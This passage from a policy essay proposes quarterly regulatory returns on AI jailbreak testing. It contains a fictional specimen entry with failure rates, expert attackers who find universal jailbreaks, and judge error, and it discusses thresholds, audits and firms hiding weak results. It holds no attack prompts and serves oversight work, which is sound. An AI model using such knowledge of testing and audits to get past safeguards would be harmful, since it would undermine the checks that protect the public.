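| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Model report at release, with regular updates for the most capable models | Not prescribed |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Public report at release, and summaries of risk from internal use, usually quarterly | Not prescribed |
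| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Similar to California's | Not prescribed |

A developer could therefore comply with all three without ever calculating an attack success rate that a regulator could compare with another firm's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects the same division, with one section on detecting and reporting critical safety incidents and another on model reports.

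The US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. When Claude Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse, notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. These commitments are useful, but they concern individual weaknesses, and the number of notices would depend on how hard each firm had searched.

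Federal officials will also soon have more outside help checking firms' claims. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under the director of national intelligence. By December, it had told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These auditors could verify a quarterly safeguard return, but someone would first have to decide what it should contain.

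Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing programme and the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and let them test models before release. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

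Britain's AISI is a well-regarded testing body, but AI developers have no general duty to report to it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls on the government to close gaps that include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of safety claims and a legal right of access to models.

### Proposals for numerical indicators

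*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes two kinds of indicator that could fill this gap, both borrowed from risk management in other industries. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the situation is, mainly through the model's capabilities but also through outside signals such as a rise in AI-assisted cybercrime. A key control indicator measures whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger.

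When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the developer must show that the corresponding control indicator has reached its target. Campos and colleagues would derive that target from a model of the risk, so that the remaining risk stays below a limit set in advance.

Suppose a model without safeguards would add $810 million a year in expected damage, and society is willing to accept $100 million. The safeguards would have to prevent at least 88% of the added damage. If a more capable model doubled the expected damage to $1.62 billion, the target would rise to 94%. A firm whose safeguards still prevented 88% would then miss its target, even though they worked as well as before.

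This has a clear advantage over a bare failure rate, because the target rises as models become more dangerous. Campos and colleagues also want the control indicator to summarise all the safeguards in a single number. This is harder, because test results for separate layers can't simply be multiplied together, and the estimate of damage depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which nobody can observe. A regulator could use the risk model to choose a rough target and then test the safeguards directly.

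*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is similarly cautious. It notes that companies had defined their limits by what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. It recommends using risk estimates to help set capability limits, but basing decisions mainly on those limits because the estimates are so uncertain.

Developers have been slow to adopt such targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies and gives one company 6% for its control indicators. That company already scored its risks out of 64 before and after safeguards, so it could easily have set a maximum post-safeguard score, but it had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that even the fuller policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The institute urged Anthropic,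 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to adopt measurable thresholds.

Politicians' proposals tend to favour categories and inspectors over failure rates. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It cites the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories as templates. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to test whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

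The proposal contains no numerical indicator, but on-site examiners at different companies would still need some common measure to reach consistent decisions. Otherwise, a strict team at one firm could demand a fix for a weakness that a lenient team at another would accept. A hazard scale also needs a way to decide whether safeguards are adequate at each level, and a tested failure rate is an obvious candidate.

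### A specimen entry

The table shows what one entry in a quarterly return could look like. The firm, the model and all the numbers are fictional. An outside auditor holds the test questions and runs the scripted test.

| Field | Fictional entry | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cyberattacks: help with developing exploits | Compare it with the regulator's list |
| Model and product version | Model K 4.1, public version, with the safeguards in use on May 12 | Match it to the firm's deployment records |
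| Definition of failure | The user receives at least half as much help as the model would give without safeguards | Regrade a sample of responses |
| Test set | 400 attacker goals that every firm forbids, unchanged since last quarter | Inspect the auditor's copy |
| Attempts | 50 per goal, in random order: 25 single messages and 25 conversations | Count them in the auditor's logs |
| Result on the first attempt | 8 of 400 goals, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.0% to 3.9%) | Rerun the test |
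| Result within 50 attempts | 36 of 400 goals, or 9.0% (6.6% to 12.2%) | Rerun the test |
| Skill and budget of expert attackers | Five outside specialists with ordinary accounts, each with up to 40 hours and $2,000 of model use | Compare time sheets with account records |
| Result of the expert search | Two of the five found a universal jailbreak, after 9 and 31 hours | Reproduce both jailbreaks |
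| Judge error | The judge missed 12 of 80 known failures (15%); people read every response it flagged | Relabel a random sample |
| False positives | The safeguards blocked 60 of 5,000 legitimate security requests (1.2%) | Rerun the fixed list |
| Severity | One jailbreak at CJS-3 and one at CJS-1 | Have an independent expert score them |
| Changes since last quarter | The firm retrained its classifier on April 20. Last quarter's results were 3 of 400 goals on the first attempt, 20 of 400 within 50 attempts, and 40 of 5,000 legitimate requests blocked | Compare with the last return and the firm's change records |

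A full return would repeat the entry for each domain and each access tier, and for a second test set with new attacks. A firm that has done too little testing could follow the nuclear rule and report its raw counts without a rate.

The two scripted results show why the number of attempts matters. The first-attempt rate rose from 0.75% to 2.0%, but if the safeguards were equally strong in both quarters, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. The rate within 50 attempts rose from 5% to 9%, and under the same assumption chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. A regulator who collected only the first-attempt rate would probably have dismissed a real decline in the safeguards. The auditor would need about 1,400 goals a quarter, instead of 400, to detect the same first-attempt change reliably.

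Failures and false positives (blocked legitimate requests) both rose, so the retrained classifier is probably worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Making the classifier more lenient should have led to more failures but fewer false positives. The firm therefore can't justify the higher failure rate by saying that the change helped more customers.

The judge's errors make a modest difference. People read every response the judge flagged, so false positives should be rare, but a 15% miss rate means the true first-attempt rate is probably about 2.4%. The 50-attempt rate needs a smaller correction, because a goal counts if the judge flags even one failure.

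### Which fields are hardest to check

An inspector could verify most of the entry from records or by repeating part of the work. For example, the inspector might rerun the first-attempt test and find 20 failures where the firm reported 8. If both tests measured the same system, chance would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time, so the inspector would have good reason to ask whether the firm had changed its safeguards for the audit.

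The skill of the expert attackers is much harder to verify. Time sheets show how long testers worked but not how good they were or how hard they tried. A firm that pays its own testers could choose people who are unlikely to find many failures. The regulator could appoint the testers itself, or have every team also attack the same older system and discount the results of any team that took unusually long to break it.

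A firm could also leave unfavourable tests out of its return. For example, it could commission five expert searches and report only the one that found nothing. Medical regulators responded to a similar problem with unpublished drug trials by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. An AI regulator could likewise require a firm to register each official test before it starts and report the outcome of every one, including any it abandoned. The firm could still run private tests to find and fix weaknesses, as long as it didn't use them in the return.

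Severity depends on judgement, so an inspector can't confirm it by counting and would need an independent score.

The regulator would also have to decide what to publish. The NRC has withheld details of its security indicators since 2004 so that they don't help a potential attacker. For AI, the regulator could publish each firm's failure rates and keep the goals, the attacks and the weakest access routes confidential. Even the rates could guide attackers to the model that is easiest to misuse, but FAR.AI and Gray Swan already publish such results.

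### What a threshold should trigger

NRC set its first threshold by looking back at dozens of reactors to find the level that 95% of them beat. An AI regulator would have too little data to do the same. Five developers would produce only 20 results per domain in a year, so the worst 5% would be a single result. The regulator could start with simpler thresholds based on a rise from the firm's own recent average and a maximum failure rate for each domain. It could tighten the maximum as evidence accumulates and, as the payment rules do, set it lower where a failure would do more damage.

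False alarms would be common. A firm that reports on four domains each quarter makes 16 comparisons a year. If an unchanged system has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold each time, the firm would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. A first crossing should therefore only require the firm to explain the change and the auditor to repeat the test with the same goals within a few weeks. If the system had to cross the threshold again in an independent test, the chance of a false alarm over the year would fall to about 4%.

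A confirmed result would justify stronger action. The regulator could send outside experts to find the cause, set a deadline for a fix and require another test afterwards. In the specimen, the experts would start with the classifier that the firm retrained in April. If the firm missed the deadline, the regulator could require stricter account checks or restrict access to the affected capability. The rate alone would be weak grounds for taking a whole model offline, because it doesn't show how much the answers help an attacker.

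A firm should report a critical jailbreak within days, as it would a serious incident, rather than wait for the end of the quarter. The regulator should respond to the jailbreak's severity even if the quarterly failure rate is low. The quarterly return would then record the same jailbreak under severity so that the two reports agree.

Regulators could also borrow the idea of rewarding good results from the payment rules, for instance by requiring fewer outside tests for firms with low failure rates. This would be riskier for AI than for payments, because no customers would complain if a firm hid a weak safeguard. A regulator that offers lighter oversight should base it on tests the firm didn't run, and keep some surprise tests for every firm.
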